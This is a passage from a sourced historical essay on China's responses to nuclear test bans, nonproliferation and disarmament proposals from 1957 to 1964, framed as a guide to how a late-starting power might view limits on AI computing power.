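# China and nuclear arms control, 1963–2026, and what the record suggests about limits on AI computing power

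## What China was late to: nuclear weapons, test bans and treaty limits

Nuclear arms control consists of the treaties, pledges and working arrangements that states use to limit nuclear weapons or lower the danger of their use. China came to it late, exploding its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, nineteen years after the United States and fourteen months after Washington, London and Moscow had signed the first treaty restricting nuclear tests. Its record since then bears on whether a power that starts late rejects limits in general or only those that keep it behind. The same question would arise if other governments asked China to accept a cap on the computing power used for AI.

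A latecomer here is a state that starts building a capability after others have it and have begun to write rules about it. A freeze holds each party near its present level and so preserves the gap between them. If the United States and China had both stopped at their warhead totals of January 2026, the United States would have kept about eight warheads for every Chinese one. Equal percentage cuts preserve that ratio but shrink the absolute gap. Halving both arsenals, for example, would reduce the gap from about 4,400 warheads to 2,200. The effect of an equal ceiling depends on its level. A ceiling far above the latecomer's arsenal constrains only the leader and leaves the latecomer room to build.

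### Where the five states stand

The table covers the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The warhead estimates come from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The test counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

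| State | First test | Last test | Total tests | Usable warheads, January 2026 | All warheads, including retired ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1945 | 1992 | 1,030 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia (tests by the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 1990 | 715 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1991 | 45 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 1996 | 210 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 1996 | 45 | 620 | 620 |

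Test counts differ slightly between lists. The US Department of Energy later raised the American total to 1,054 by adding 24 joint tests with Britain, while the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* gives 1,032. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Don't Resume Nuclear Testing* counts 47 Chinese tests. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington), the totals also include 27 American and 116 Soviet "peaceful nuclear explosions", which were for civilian purposes such as excavation. The warhead figures are less certain than the test counts, because most of the nine nuclear-armed states disclose little and are disclosing less.

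These corrections don't change the main point that China is much further behind the United States in tests than in weapons. The United States has conducted about 23 tests for each Chinese test, but holds only about six usable warheads for each Chinese one. The warhead ratio has been falling as China's arsenal grows, while the test ratio has not changed since 1996.

### What a nuclear test gives its owner

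Weapons designers test a device to learn whether it explodes with the force they calculated and to collect measurements for the next design. Much of that design work goes into making warheads smaller, because a missile can lift only so much weight. A missile that has to travel by road to avoid attack can lift less than a large one in a silo. According to Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, China's earlier warheads were too large and heavy for the road-mobile intercontinental missile that became the backbone of its force, and its designers needed a series of test explosions to perfect a lighter one.

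Test data remain useful after testing stops. The United States now maintains its warheads with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and these tools are useful partly because of the results of its old tests. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical assessment for the US government, describes how France prepared to stop testing. French planners knew that their existing warheads would age and that, without tests, they could not guarantee identical replacements. So they designed new weapons around a "robust warhead" concept, which they validated in a final series of explosions that began in 1995. Those tests allowed France to do without further ones, and it then signed the test ban.

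The National Research Council concluded that, under a test ban, states can deploy with confidence only weapons within the range of designs they have already tested. A ban therefore has unequal effects, even though it allows every state zero tests. A state that has already run a thousand tests has a wide range of designs to work with, while one that has run none has to rely on designs simple enough to trust untested. Kulacki adds that each further test yields less new information than the one before, so in theory China should learn more from a forty-sixth test than the United States would from a 1,031st.

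Secret testing would not easily make up the difference. In a 2002 report, the National Research Council judged that, with the international monitoring system fully working, no state could confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). According to a 2026 article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tests of between one and one hundred tons would help experienced states check parts of their computer codes and develop low-yield weapons. The article, which relies on the 2012 assessment, adds that new strategic weapons outside a state's test experience would probably require several multi-kiloton explosions, which monitors would be likely to detect.

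This argument has limits, because a test ban doesn't cap the number of warheads or missiles, and both Russia and China modernised their forces after they stopped testing. By then China also had substantial test experience, and the National Research Council grouped it with Russia on that basis. Kulacki thinks China and the United States may both now be able to develop reliable new designs without explosive tests. A ban therefore holds a latecomer back most before its first test, and less with each test it completes.

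The test counts in the table can mislead. Britain has the same 45 tests as China, yet it helped to write the 1963 treaty, when it had conducted 23. But Britain did not rely only on its own tests. It tested in Nevada, and its weapons establishment works closely with the American laboratories. China had no such partner after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. France, the other late starter among the five, is a closer comparison. In *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*, a SIPRI review of the 1994 negotiations, Arnett reported that France might conduct as many as 20 more tests and might not sign until it had finished them, unless the treaty allowed small explosions. China and France had very different governments, but both wanted to complete their tests first, which suggests that starting late explains at least part of their behaviour.

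Kulacki recalls a 2002 talk in Beijing in which a scientist who had played a key role in China's test programme told his colleagues that the two superpowers had wanted the comprehensive test ban to lock in their advantage. American documents from the earlier round of test-ban diplomacy give this suspicion some support. In a 1963 memorandum to Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff summarised the arguments of test-ban supporters. The first was that a ban would let the United States "hold its nuclear technological superiority over the USSR". *Time* reported in *Defense* that McNamara told the Senate that year that the United States would maintain or even increase its military superiority under the new treaty. But the rival in the memorandum was the Soviet Union, and the second argument it listed was the danger of proliferation and a continuing arms race. McNamara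 also had to reassure a sceptical Senate. The motives were mixed, but a latecomer could see how the limit would affect it without knowing exactly why the leading powers wanted it.

### Four kinds of agreement

Nuclear agreements fall into four kinds, and they ask different things of a latecomer.

Bans on testing limit what weapons designers can learn. The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963, which China denounced, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its sponsors had tried for years to ban all tests but settled for a treaty that, according to the National Security Archive (2003), dealt with the problem of fallout. Underground tests remained legal. According to the Arms Control Association's yearly figures, the United States had conducted 347 tests and the Soviet Union 221 by the end of 1963. China had conducted none by then, so if it had joined, even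 its first test would have had to be underground. The United States later conducted another 683 tests and the Soviet Union another 494. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 also covers underground tests, prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, are not parties.

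Bans on spreading nuclear weapons, chiefly the NPT, limit which states may have them. Such a ban gives an advantage to the states allowed to have the weapons and is the harshest kind of freeze for the others, since it holds them at zero.

Numerical ceilings limit how many weapons a state may hold or deploy. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, those on weapons of intercontinental range) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, of which Kristensen and Korda estimate Russia has nearly 1,800. China was never a party. Whether a similar ceiling would freeze China's arsenal depends on the number chosen. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar cited in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*,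 doubts that China would exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has.

Risk reduction measures lower the chance of nuclear use without limiting weapons. For example, two countries can agree to give notice before a missile launch, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. They can also each keep an office open around the clock to pass urgent messages. The United States used its office on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that American forces had gone on alert for defensive reasons. The declaration that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is a risk reduction measure as far as their own arsenals are concerned, because it promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but sets no numerical limits.

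### How the NPT and the Conference on Disarmament work

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had first tested a little over two years before that date and had conducted five tests by then. India did not qualify because it first tested in 1974. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them. The other parties promise not to acquire any, and accept inspection of their civilian nuclear work by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, though it sets no deadline. SIPRI's *Increasing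 focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Karim Haggag, calling this exchange the treaty's "grand bargain". The parties failed to agree on a final document at each of the last three review conferences, most recently in May 2026. Changing the definition of a nuclear-weapon state would be very hard, since an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty as well as a majority of all parties.

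The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which states negotiated the CTBT, has 65 members, according to UNODA. It works by consensus, so in practice any single member can block a decision. A UNODA paper (2026) traces this rule to a 1978 special session of the UN General Assembly, which wrote it into the body's mandate. *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?*, a critical article, blames the body's failure to produce any agreement since 1996 on an "extreme version of the consensus rule" and on members' habit of putting national preference first. But consensus has an obvious attraction for a latecomer with a seat, because the other members cannot adopt a text there over its objection.

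### What each answer would predict

If latecomers reject limits as such, China should have refused agreements of all four kinds, regardless of the level they set or how far it had caught up. If latecomers reject only limits that keep them behind, China's response should have varied more. Its resistance to test bans should have weakened as it carried out more tests. It should have viewed the NPT more favorably than the PTBT, since the NPT's 1967 cutoff placed China among the recognized nuclear-weapon states. It should have refused ceilings near existing levels but been willing at least to discuss ones that left it room to grow.

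Timing alone is not enough to show which of these answers is right. While China was catching up in weapons, its wealth, leadership and diplomatic standing also changed, and any of those changes could have made it readier to sign. Risk-reduction measures are a better test. The weaker side can agree to launch notices or a hotline without forgoing warheads or test data, so if China refused those too, the wish to close a gap would not be enough to explain its refusal.

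## 1957–1963: the loss of Soviet help and the denunciation of the Partial Test Ban Treaty

China's nuclear weapons programme began with the prospect of Soviet help. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of declassified American documents, dates Mao Zedong's decision to start a full-scale effort to January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. On 15 October 1957 Moscow secretly agreed to supply technical data for making nuclear weapons. In a statement of 15 August 1963, quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (The China Quarterly, 1965), the Chinese government claimed that the deal included a sample atomic bomb and that the Soviet government "unilaterally tore up" the agreement on 20 June 1959.

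The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and helped China plan a plutonium plant. But according to Burr and Richelson, it ended its assistance before sending the sample bomb or any of the plant's key components. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told President Kennedy in October 1963 that his country "did not give anything to the Chinese". He left out the reactor, but the Soviet and Chinese accounts roughly agree about the bomb. China carried on alone with a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a test site at Lop Nur, in the far west.

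Moscow's reasons are less certain. An Indian foreign ministry paper, *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964), lists three: Soviet talks with Washington about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, the protection China already had from its allies' weapons, and the burden on a poor economy. Sinha wrote the paper little more than a year after India lost a border war with China, and he treats most Chinese statements on disarmament as tactics. If he is right about the talks with Washington, China lost its supply of weapons data partly because the leading powers had begun to discuss limits.

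Losing that help probably made a test ban a greater obstacle to China's weapons program. In May 1958, seven months after the agreement, Foreign Minister Chen Yi told West German correspondents that he supported a suspension of nuclear tests. According to the China Quarterly article, he told German correspondents that same month that China would make atomic bombs. A country that expected Soviet weapons data could support a suspension more easily than one that had to learn from its own tests. But the interview did not commit China to a suspension, and one of Chen's stated reasons for supporting one was the danger of nuclear weapons in Japan.

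From August 1962 the Soviet government responded favourably to American proposals for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Beijing protested bitterly. In memoranda that Sinha quotes, it told Moscow not to "act for China" by accepting an obligation to refrain from making nuclear weapons, and said it would not tolerate any Soviet–American treaty that took away China's right to make them. China also denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Moscow signed the following summer, although it did not limit the manufacture of nuclear weapons.

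### What the treaty banned and what it left open

American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the PTBT in Moscow on 25 July 1963. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. The five-article text in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) allows underground explosions only if they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

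Parties also promise not to encourage or take part in anyone else's tests in the air, in space or under water. This would have barred the Soviet Union from helping with an atmospheric test in China, even if the two countries had reconciled. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so each of the three can block any change. The treaty has no inspection provisions and sets no limits on making, storing, deploying or using nuclear weapons.

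The treaty allowed every party to test underground, but this was more useful to states that had already tested. The United States and the Soviet Union kept what they had learned from earlier tests, including those in the atmosphere, while a newcomer would have had to begin underground.

A country's first nuclear test is harder to conduct underground. Engineers have to bury the device deep enough to contain the debris, and the necessary depth depends on the force of the explosion, which the designers of a first bomb know only from calculation. If they underestimate it, the explosion may vent, and the state breaches the treaty if debris crosses its border. An underground test also cannot show whether a complete weapon works, because a bomb dropped from an aircraft or a warhead carried by a missile would normally explode in the air. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep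 improving their designs underground, which they did.

A latecomer that signed the treaty could still have built a bomb, but it would have faced more work and more risk for less information. Lop Nur's position deep in China's interior would also have made debris from a small accident less likely to leave the country. A ban on all tests would have been a stronger freeze, because it would have barred any signatory that had not yet tested from starting.

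### The statement of 31 July 1963

On 19 July, six days before negotiators finished the treaty's text, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an editorial titled "U.S. Nuclear Fraud Exposed". On 29 July, the New China News Agency said that the treaty could not restrict the United States but could restrict socialist countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Blackmail* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The government issued its formal statement two days later.

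The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It complained that the sponsors were presenting a narrow measure as a step towards peace, and calming public opinion while their own arsenals grew. "Fraud" is a strong word for a treaty that has "partial" in its usual name and a preamble that openly describes a ban on all tests as a goal still to be reached. The signatories also made a real concession by giving up their own tests in the open air. But states did not conclude the promised ban on all tests for another 33 years, so the Chinese suspicion looks more justified in hindsight than it did in 1963.

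China also argued that the treaty separated ending tests from banning the weapons themselves. According to a summary in Taiwan Today, published by the rival Chinese government in Taipei, Beijing said that this legalised the continued manufacture, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons by the three powers. The treaty restricts none of those activities, but it did not legalise them either. The three powers had already been making and storing nuclear weapons without a treaty, and signing this one did not change their legal position. China's stronger argument was the political one that governments that had signed one agreement might feel less pressure to negotiate the next.

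Beijing also charged that the treaty consolidated a nuclear monopoly. Wang Bingnan, China's ambassador in Warsaw, made this charge to his American counterpart, John Cabot, at a meeting on 7 August. Cabot's report, *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), records Wang's argument that the treaty left the United States free to make, move, test underground and use nuclear weapons while "binding hands of peace-loving countries". Wang concluded that the treaty increased the danger of nuclear war. He cited American nuclear-armed units in Korea and Taiwan, fortifications on Guam, and aircraft carriers and submarines in the Pacific.

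Much of this threat was real, and Burr and Richelson confirm that the United States had put nuclear weapons on Taiwan. Wang's conclusion was weaker, because American forces around China would have been just as dangerous without the treaty. The treaty could raise the risk of war only by delaying a Chinese deterrent, so Wang's argument depended on the claim that it did so.

Wang also asked how a few nuclear powers could settle a question that affected everyone, and said that no major international question could be settled without China. Fairer terms would not have met this objection if the same three governments had written the treaty. Cabot replied that Washington wanted general disarmament but could not accept it without verification. He regretted China's rejection of the treaty, which he described as a first step and Wang called a "dirty fraud".

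The July statement also proposed that all countries abolish nuclear weapons. As an interim measure, it asked for an end to all tests, including underground ones, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. China wanted this complete test ban as part of a package that included the withdrawal of American bases, and would not accept the ban alone. The China Quarterly article cites a People's Daily editorial of November 1964, a month after China's first test, which ruled out joining a test ban even if it covered underground explosions. This suggests that the treaty's exception for underground tests was not Beijing's main objection.

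Chinese sources outside the formal statement gave other motives. Chen Yi told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were the mark of a first-class power and that China needed tests for its prestige. That motive would have led China to reject a test ban even if the ban had barely hindered its weapons designers. The People's Daily gave another reason a week after the government in Taipei joined the treaty on 23 August. It wrote that if Beijing had signed, both governments would have been parties, and Beijing would have been drawn into a "two Chinas" trap. Because China had refused to sign three weeks before Taipei joined, this looks more like an added reason than the original one.

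### The exchange with Moscow

Beijing attacked the Soviet Union, its ally and one of the treaty's authors, as fiercely as it attacked Washington. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), which covers the two weeks from 25 July, reports a Chinese charge that the agreement betrayed the Soviet people, and a Soviet reply that called the charge "impudent". Moscow issued a formal statement on 3 August. China answered on 15 August, accusing the Soviet government of tearing up the 1957 agreement. Beijing could now explain its distrust publicly by pointing out that the ally asking it to do without a bomb had already broken a promise to help it build one.

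In its reply of 21 August, the Soviet government said that Chinese leaders could attack the treaty only because Soviet might protected them, according to The Press' *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* (1963). It also grouped them with American "wild men", West German "revenge-seekers" and "French extremists". Beijing had already rejected the idea of Soviet protection on 15 August, when it described as chauvinistic the claim that socialist countries depended on Soviet nuclear weapons for their survival. China published another long statement on 1 September, and the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) followed on 21 September.

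The insults reflected a disagreement about how much the treaty would harm China. If China could count on Soviet protection, delaying its own bomb would do it little harm, and its demand for one would look like vanity or ambition. Without that protection, the delay would leave China exposed to the American forces that Wang had listed. The events of 1959 gave Beijing some reason to doubt Soviet promises, although refusing to supply a bomb is different from refusing to defend an ally. A latecomer has more to fear from a freeze when it has no ally it can rely on.

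### What Washington hoped to do about China

China also accused the two superpowers of working together against it. On 22 July, it charged that Washington was exploiting the Sino-Soviet quarrel to win Moscow's support for keeping China from becoming a nuclear power (*China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*, in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). In August, the State Department dismissed a similar broadcast as propaganda, and its spokesman said the two governments had no specific agreement on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (*U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, Papers Past). American records support that denial but also show that Washington had sought Soviet help against China's programme.

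Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the main purpose of the test-ban negotiations was to "halt or delay" a Chinese atomic capability. He thought a treaty without China would not mean very much, and he expected the Soviet leaders to share his interest in using one to put pressure on China. The next day Averell Harriman, who would later negotiate the treaty, wrote to him that Washington and Moscow together could force China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear facilities. Six months later the negotiators settled for a partial ban. This suited Kennedy's purpose less well than a complete ban would have, because it left even a Chinese signatory free to test underground.

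In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might persuade or force China to sign a test ban treaty. Their study of 29 April listed diplomatic campaigns, sabotage, a naval blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. In his covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called the use of overt force "unrealistic", because China might not comply with a treaty it signed under duress. The Chiefs thought that joint measures with the Soviet Union had the best chance of success. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a guide to the documents, comments that the Chiefs had not understood how deep the Sino-Soviet split had become.

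Kennedy still took the idea to Moscow. On 15 July he instructed Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or would accept American action. Khrushchev declined to discuss it, saying that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, adds that he would not admit to being worried. His colleagues may have been more concerned. In September the State Department's intelligence chief, Hughes (1963), judged in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the Soviet leadership was clearly against a Chinese bomb. But Khrushchev could hardly plan an attack on a fellow communist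 state with an American envoy, especially just after talks with a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had broken down in Moscow.

Historians disagree about whether "action" in Kennedy's instruction meant a military strike. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy had wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later insisted that such discussions had not been serious planning. But Burr and Richelson found that on 31 July, the day of China's statement, the Pentagon secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on the Chinese nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs completed the plan in December.

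In September Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou by air without being shot down. American analysts wrongly believed that Baotou held a reactor making plutonium for bombs. Baotou made uranium compounds and fuel components, and the material for China's first bomb was to come from Lanzhou. By October Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had completed a study concluding that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, and the United States never attacked.

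Washington and Moscow also saw that the treaty could isolate China. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported a theory that Khrushchev wanted as many signatures as possible so that China would stand alone on an issue that mattered greatly to poorer countries. Yuri Zhukov, a Pravda editor, had told Harriman that if "all 130 countries" joined, the pressure on Beijing would be extremely great, especially from Africa. Harriman called the theory too nebulous to guide his negotiating, but the approach made sense because a treaty binds only its parties. If China refused to sign, the treaty could put peaceful pressure on it only through other countries' disapproval.

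Chinese leaders could not read these papers in 1963, but they had Kennedy's public remarks. At a press conference on 1 August, for example, he spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he wanted to take steps to make a nuclear China less likely. Chinese leaders were largely right about American intentions, but preventing a Chinese bomb was never the only aim. Harriman's own proposal was also meant to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands.

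### How much of the monopoly charge was true

China's charge of "monopoly" was wrong as a description of the law. The PTBT did not forbid any state to make nuclear weapons, and it let any party test them underground. The three sponsors were also not the only nuclear powers, since France had been testing since 1960 and, like China, refused to sign. But China was right that the treaty's limit was harder on a state that had not yet tested. The sponsors had also kept a veto over amendments, and the American president had privately said that China's programme was his main target.

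Most non-nuclear states signed anyway. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) reproduces the signatures that governments added in London alone between 8 August and 9 October. Diplomatic pressure from both superpowers may have helped, but the terms were also attractive. A government with no bomb programme gave up only tests it had no plans to conduct. In return, the three powers stopped adding fallout to the air its people breathed, which was a benefit even if the treaty did nothing to reduce those powers' arsenals. If its plans changed, it could test underground or leave with three months' notice.

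In mid-1963 China's Lanzhou plant was only months from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb, although American analysts did not know it. The treaty's inequality, a remote matter for most signatories, therefore affected a Chinese test only fourteen months away.

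## 1964: the first test, the no-first-use pledge and the call to abolish nuclear weapons

China exploded its first nuclear device at Lop Nur at 3 p.m. on 16 October 1964. It was an implosion device, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material to set off a chain reaction. The core was highly enriched uranium, which surprised American officials, who had expected plutonium. On 19 October Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that plutonium was probable. Later that day, debris from the explosion suggested uranium instead, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes a November report in which State Department analysts still could not say where the uranium had come from. President Johnson (1964),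 in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, called the test "low yield" and the device "crude".

In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, China said that American threats had forced it to develop nuclear weapons. It cited submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait, plans for a shared NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany, and several dozen underground tests that it said the United States had conducted since the PTBT. Chinese leaders' private remarks support the claim about threats. Burr quotes Mao telling the Politburo in April 1956, "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing".

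Beijing also claimed that its bomb would help to abolish nuclear weapons. It argued that the nuclear powers were "haughty" because their opponents had no such weapons, and that once those opponents had them, nuclear threats would work less well and abolition would become more likely. A Chinese bomb would plausibly blunt American threats, but the Soviet precedent did not support the claim about abolition. The Soviet Union had broken the American monopoly in 1949, and both arsenals had grown ever since.

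### The abolition plan of July 1963

China had already proposed abolition when it denounced the PTBT on 31 July 1963. Under its plan, every country would promise not to use, make, test, store, export or import nuclear weapons. Countries would also destroy their existing weapons and delivery systems, and close the facilities that researched, tested and made nuclear weapons. The premier, Zhou Enlai, sent the text to other heads of government on 2 August, and Peking Review (1963), a Chinese magazine for foreign readers, printed it. A conference of all heads of government would discuss the plan, including four measures to be taken first. The table shows roughly what those four measures would have required.

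| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Britain and France | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close all bases on foreign soil and bring nuclear weapons home | Leave its bases in Asia and western Europe | Leave its bases in eastern Europe | Leave their bases in West Germany and overseas | Nothing, as it had no foreign bases |
| Create nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, central Europe, Africa and Latin America | Remove nuclear weapons from its own territory, if the text is read literally | The same | Keep nuclear weapons out of the zones; France would also have to stop testing in Algeria | Give up its bomb programme |
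| Stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in technical data for making them | End its weapons cooperation with Britain | Little, as it had already stopped helping China | Britain would lose American help | Little, as it had already lost Soviet help |
| End all nuclear tests | Give up underground tests | Give up underground tests | Stop testing | Never conduct a first test |

Although the proposed nuclear-free zones were listed among the first steps, they were drastic. The Asian and Pacific zone was to include "the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan". If nuclear-free meant no nuclear weapons on a member's territory, the two largest powers would have had to remove their weapons from their own soil. They would also have lost their foreign bases, leaving them almost nowhere on land to keep nuclear weapons. The plan had no provision for inspection, so neither could have known whether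 the other had complied. Cabot had good reason to insist on verification at the Warsaw meeting that August.

At the same meeting Wang gave Cabot a draft joint announcement, which the State Department summarised in its record. Under the draft, the two governments would propose the Asian and Pacific zone together, and the United States alone would promise to withdraw all its military bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. Wang was so anxious for an answer that he asked to hold the next meeting earlier.

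### Why abolition suited a latecomer

In 1963 China was close to its first nuclear test, which the plan's nuclear-free zone and test ban would each have prevented. But China would have given up a bomb it did not yet have in exchange for the United States giving up the weapons Beijing most feared. China's very large army would also have counted for more in a world without nuclear weapons. The PTBT, by contrast, hindered China and left the American arsenal intact.

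A total ban also answered the complaint that a freeze would preserve the gap in weapons, because every country would have none. The leading powers would still have known more about making nuclear weapons and could probably have rebuilt their arsenals faster. Closing the laboratories would have reduced that advantage but not removed it, because scientists would have kept their knowledge.

Beijing also had little reason to expect Washington to accept, so it risked little by making a sweeping offer. The State Department had dismissed an earlier proposal by Zhou for a nuclear-free zone in Asia and the western Pacific as "meaningless propaganda", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Rejects Chinese Call For Pact*. If Washington refused again, China could present itself as the side that wanted more disarmament and blame its own bomb on the refusal. It did so in the 1964 statement, arguing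 that it would not have needed nuclear weapons if other countries had agreed to abolish them.

The Chinese Communist Party came close to describing this tactic itself. In a letter to the Soviet party on 14 June 1963, it wrote that communists needed to propose general disarmament to "expose and combat" the imperialists' preparations for war. But it added that a combined struggle could force the imperialists to accept some kind of agreement, so the proposals were not purely for show. Burr cites a CIA report from October 1961 in which General Luo Ruiqing, the chief of China's general staff, said that China would not let a test ban "cheat" it out of a nuclear arsenal, which is harder to reconcile with a wish for abolition.

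China's demands also changed once it had tested. In 1963 it had listed an end to all tests among the first measures to take. In October 1964 it again called for a summit of all countries to discuss abolition, but now proposed that, as a first step, states that had nuclear weapons, or might soon have them, promise not to use them against each other, against countries without them or in nuclear-free zones. China said that it understood the "good wishes" of those who wanted all tests to stop, but it did not ask for a halt. It now had a test programme to protect. The change was not entirely self-serving, because the new first step was also easier for the other powers, which no longer had to close any bases.

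### How other governments responded

Zhou wrote to heads of government again on 17 October to propose the summit (The Press, *Appeal by China*, 1964). In mid-December the French diplomat Claude Chayet reported from Beijing that six more governments had replied, after a first group of fourteen (*Telegram number 1508-10 from Claude Chayet*, 1964). Romania endorsed the Chinese position without reservation, as North Korea, Albania and North Vietnam had done. Gromyko also commented favourably at the United Nations, although Moscow and Beijing had traded insults over disarmament a year earlier.

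President Johnson did not mention the pledge or the summit in his statement on the test. He said that the explosion was no surprise, that it takes many years to get from a first device to a stockpile of reliable weapons, and that the United States would keep its defence commitments in Asia. This was in line with the advice of Robert Johnson, the State Department planner who had studied the effects of a Chinese bomb and had recommended a low-key response so that Washington would not make the test look more important than it was.

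Officials also looked for ways to limit what China could do next. On 20 October, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin suggested to US secretary of state Dean Rusk that they might extend the test ban to all environments. If China had then joined, it would have had to stop after a single test. Rusk replied that the United States needed adequate verification, and Dobrynin restated the usual Soviet position.

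China gained some diplomatic standing from the test. According to Burr, Rusk was disappointed that other governments had not condemned it more strongly. On 28 October James Thomson, on the staff of the National Security Council, advised that after the presidential election Washington should show that it was willing to discuss nuclear arms control in a forum that included China. His colleague Robert Komer wrote in November that the test was itself a reason to hold such talks. Rusk disagreed and warned Johnson that a softer line on admitting Beijing to the United Nations would reward its behaviour. The president was inclined to listen to him. But Wang's claim in 1963 that no major question could be settled without China now had some support inside the White House.

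When Yugoslavia proposed a world disarmament conference at the United Nations, the American representatives Stevenson and Foster warned in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* that it would be "seriously inimical to our interests". They expected to be in a small minority, facing Soviet and Chinese representatives before an audience that favored the Soviet and Chinese side. China could therefore gain from proposing a summit of all countries even if no one agreed to its plan. Washington would have to either attend a conference where it expected to be outnumbered or explain why it opposed one on disarmament.

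### What the no-first-use pledge promised

In the 1964 statement, China also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Such a pledge allows a state to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but not to use them to rescue a losing conventional army or to destroy an enemy's missiles before they are launched.

China gave up little by renouncing those options in 1964. Three days after the test, Defense Secretary McNamara told congressional leaders that the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons in the part of its force that could survive an attack, and that its war plans included Chinese targets. A Chinese first strike against such a force would have been close to suicidal. On the day of the test, State Department planners judged Chinese first use against Asian nations "highly unlikely" because of this difference in strength, a judgment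 that did not require trusting the pledge. Another American official thought the real problem was that a Chinese bomb might cancel out American nuclear threats, which was Beijing's stated purpose for building it.

The United States would have given up more than China by making the same pledge. It had allies to defend in Europe and Asia, and it kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if they were losing a conventional war. A no-first-use rule would have removed part of that protection, while China could still have used its weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which was all it needed them for. The rule also would not have limited how many weapons China could build.

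The pledge also made it easier for China to settle for a small force. Destroying an enemy's missiles first takes many accurate weapons, but a state that plans only to retaliate needs enough weapons for some to survive a first strike, and it need not match its enemy's total.

### Whether the pledge was credible

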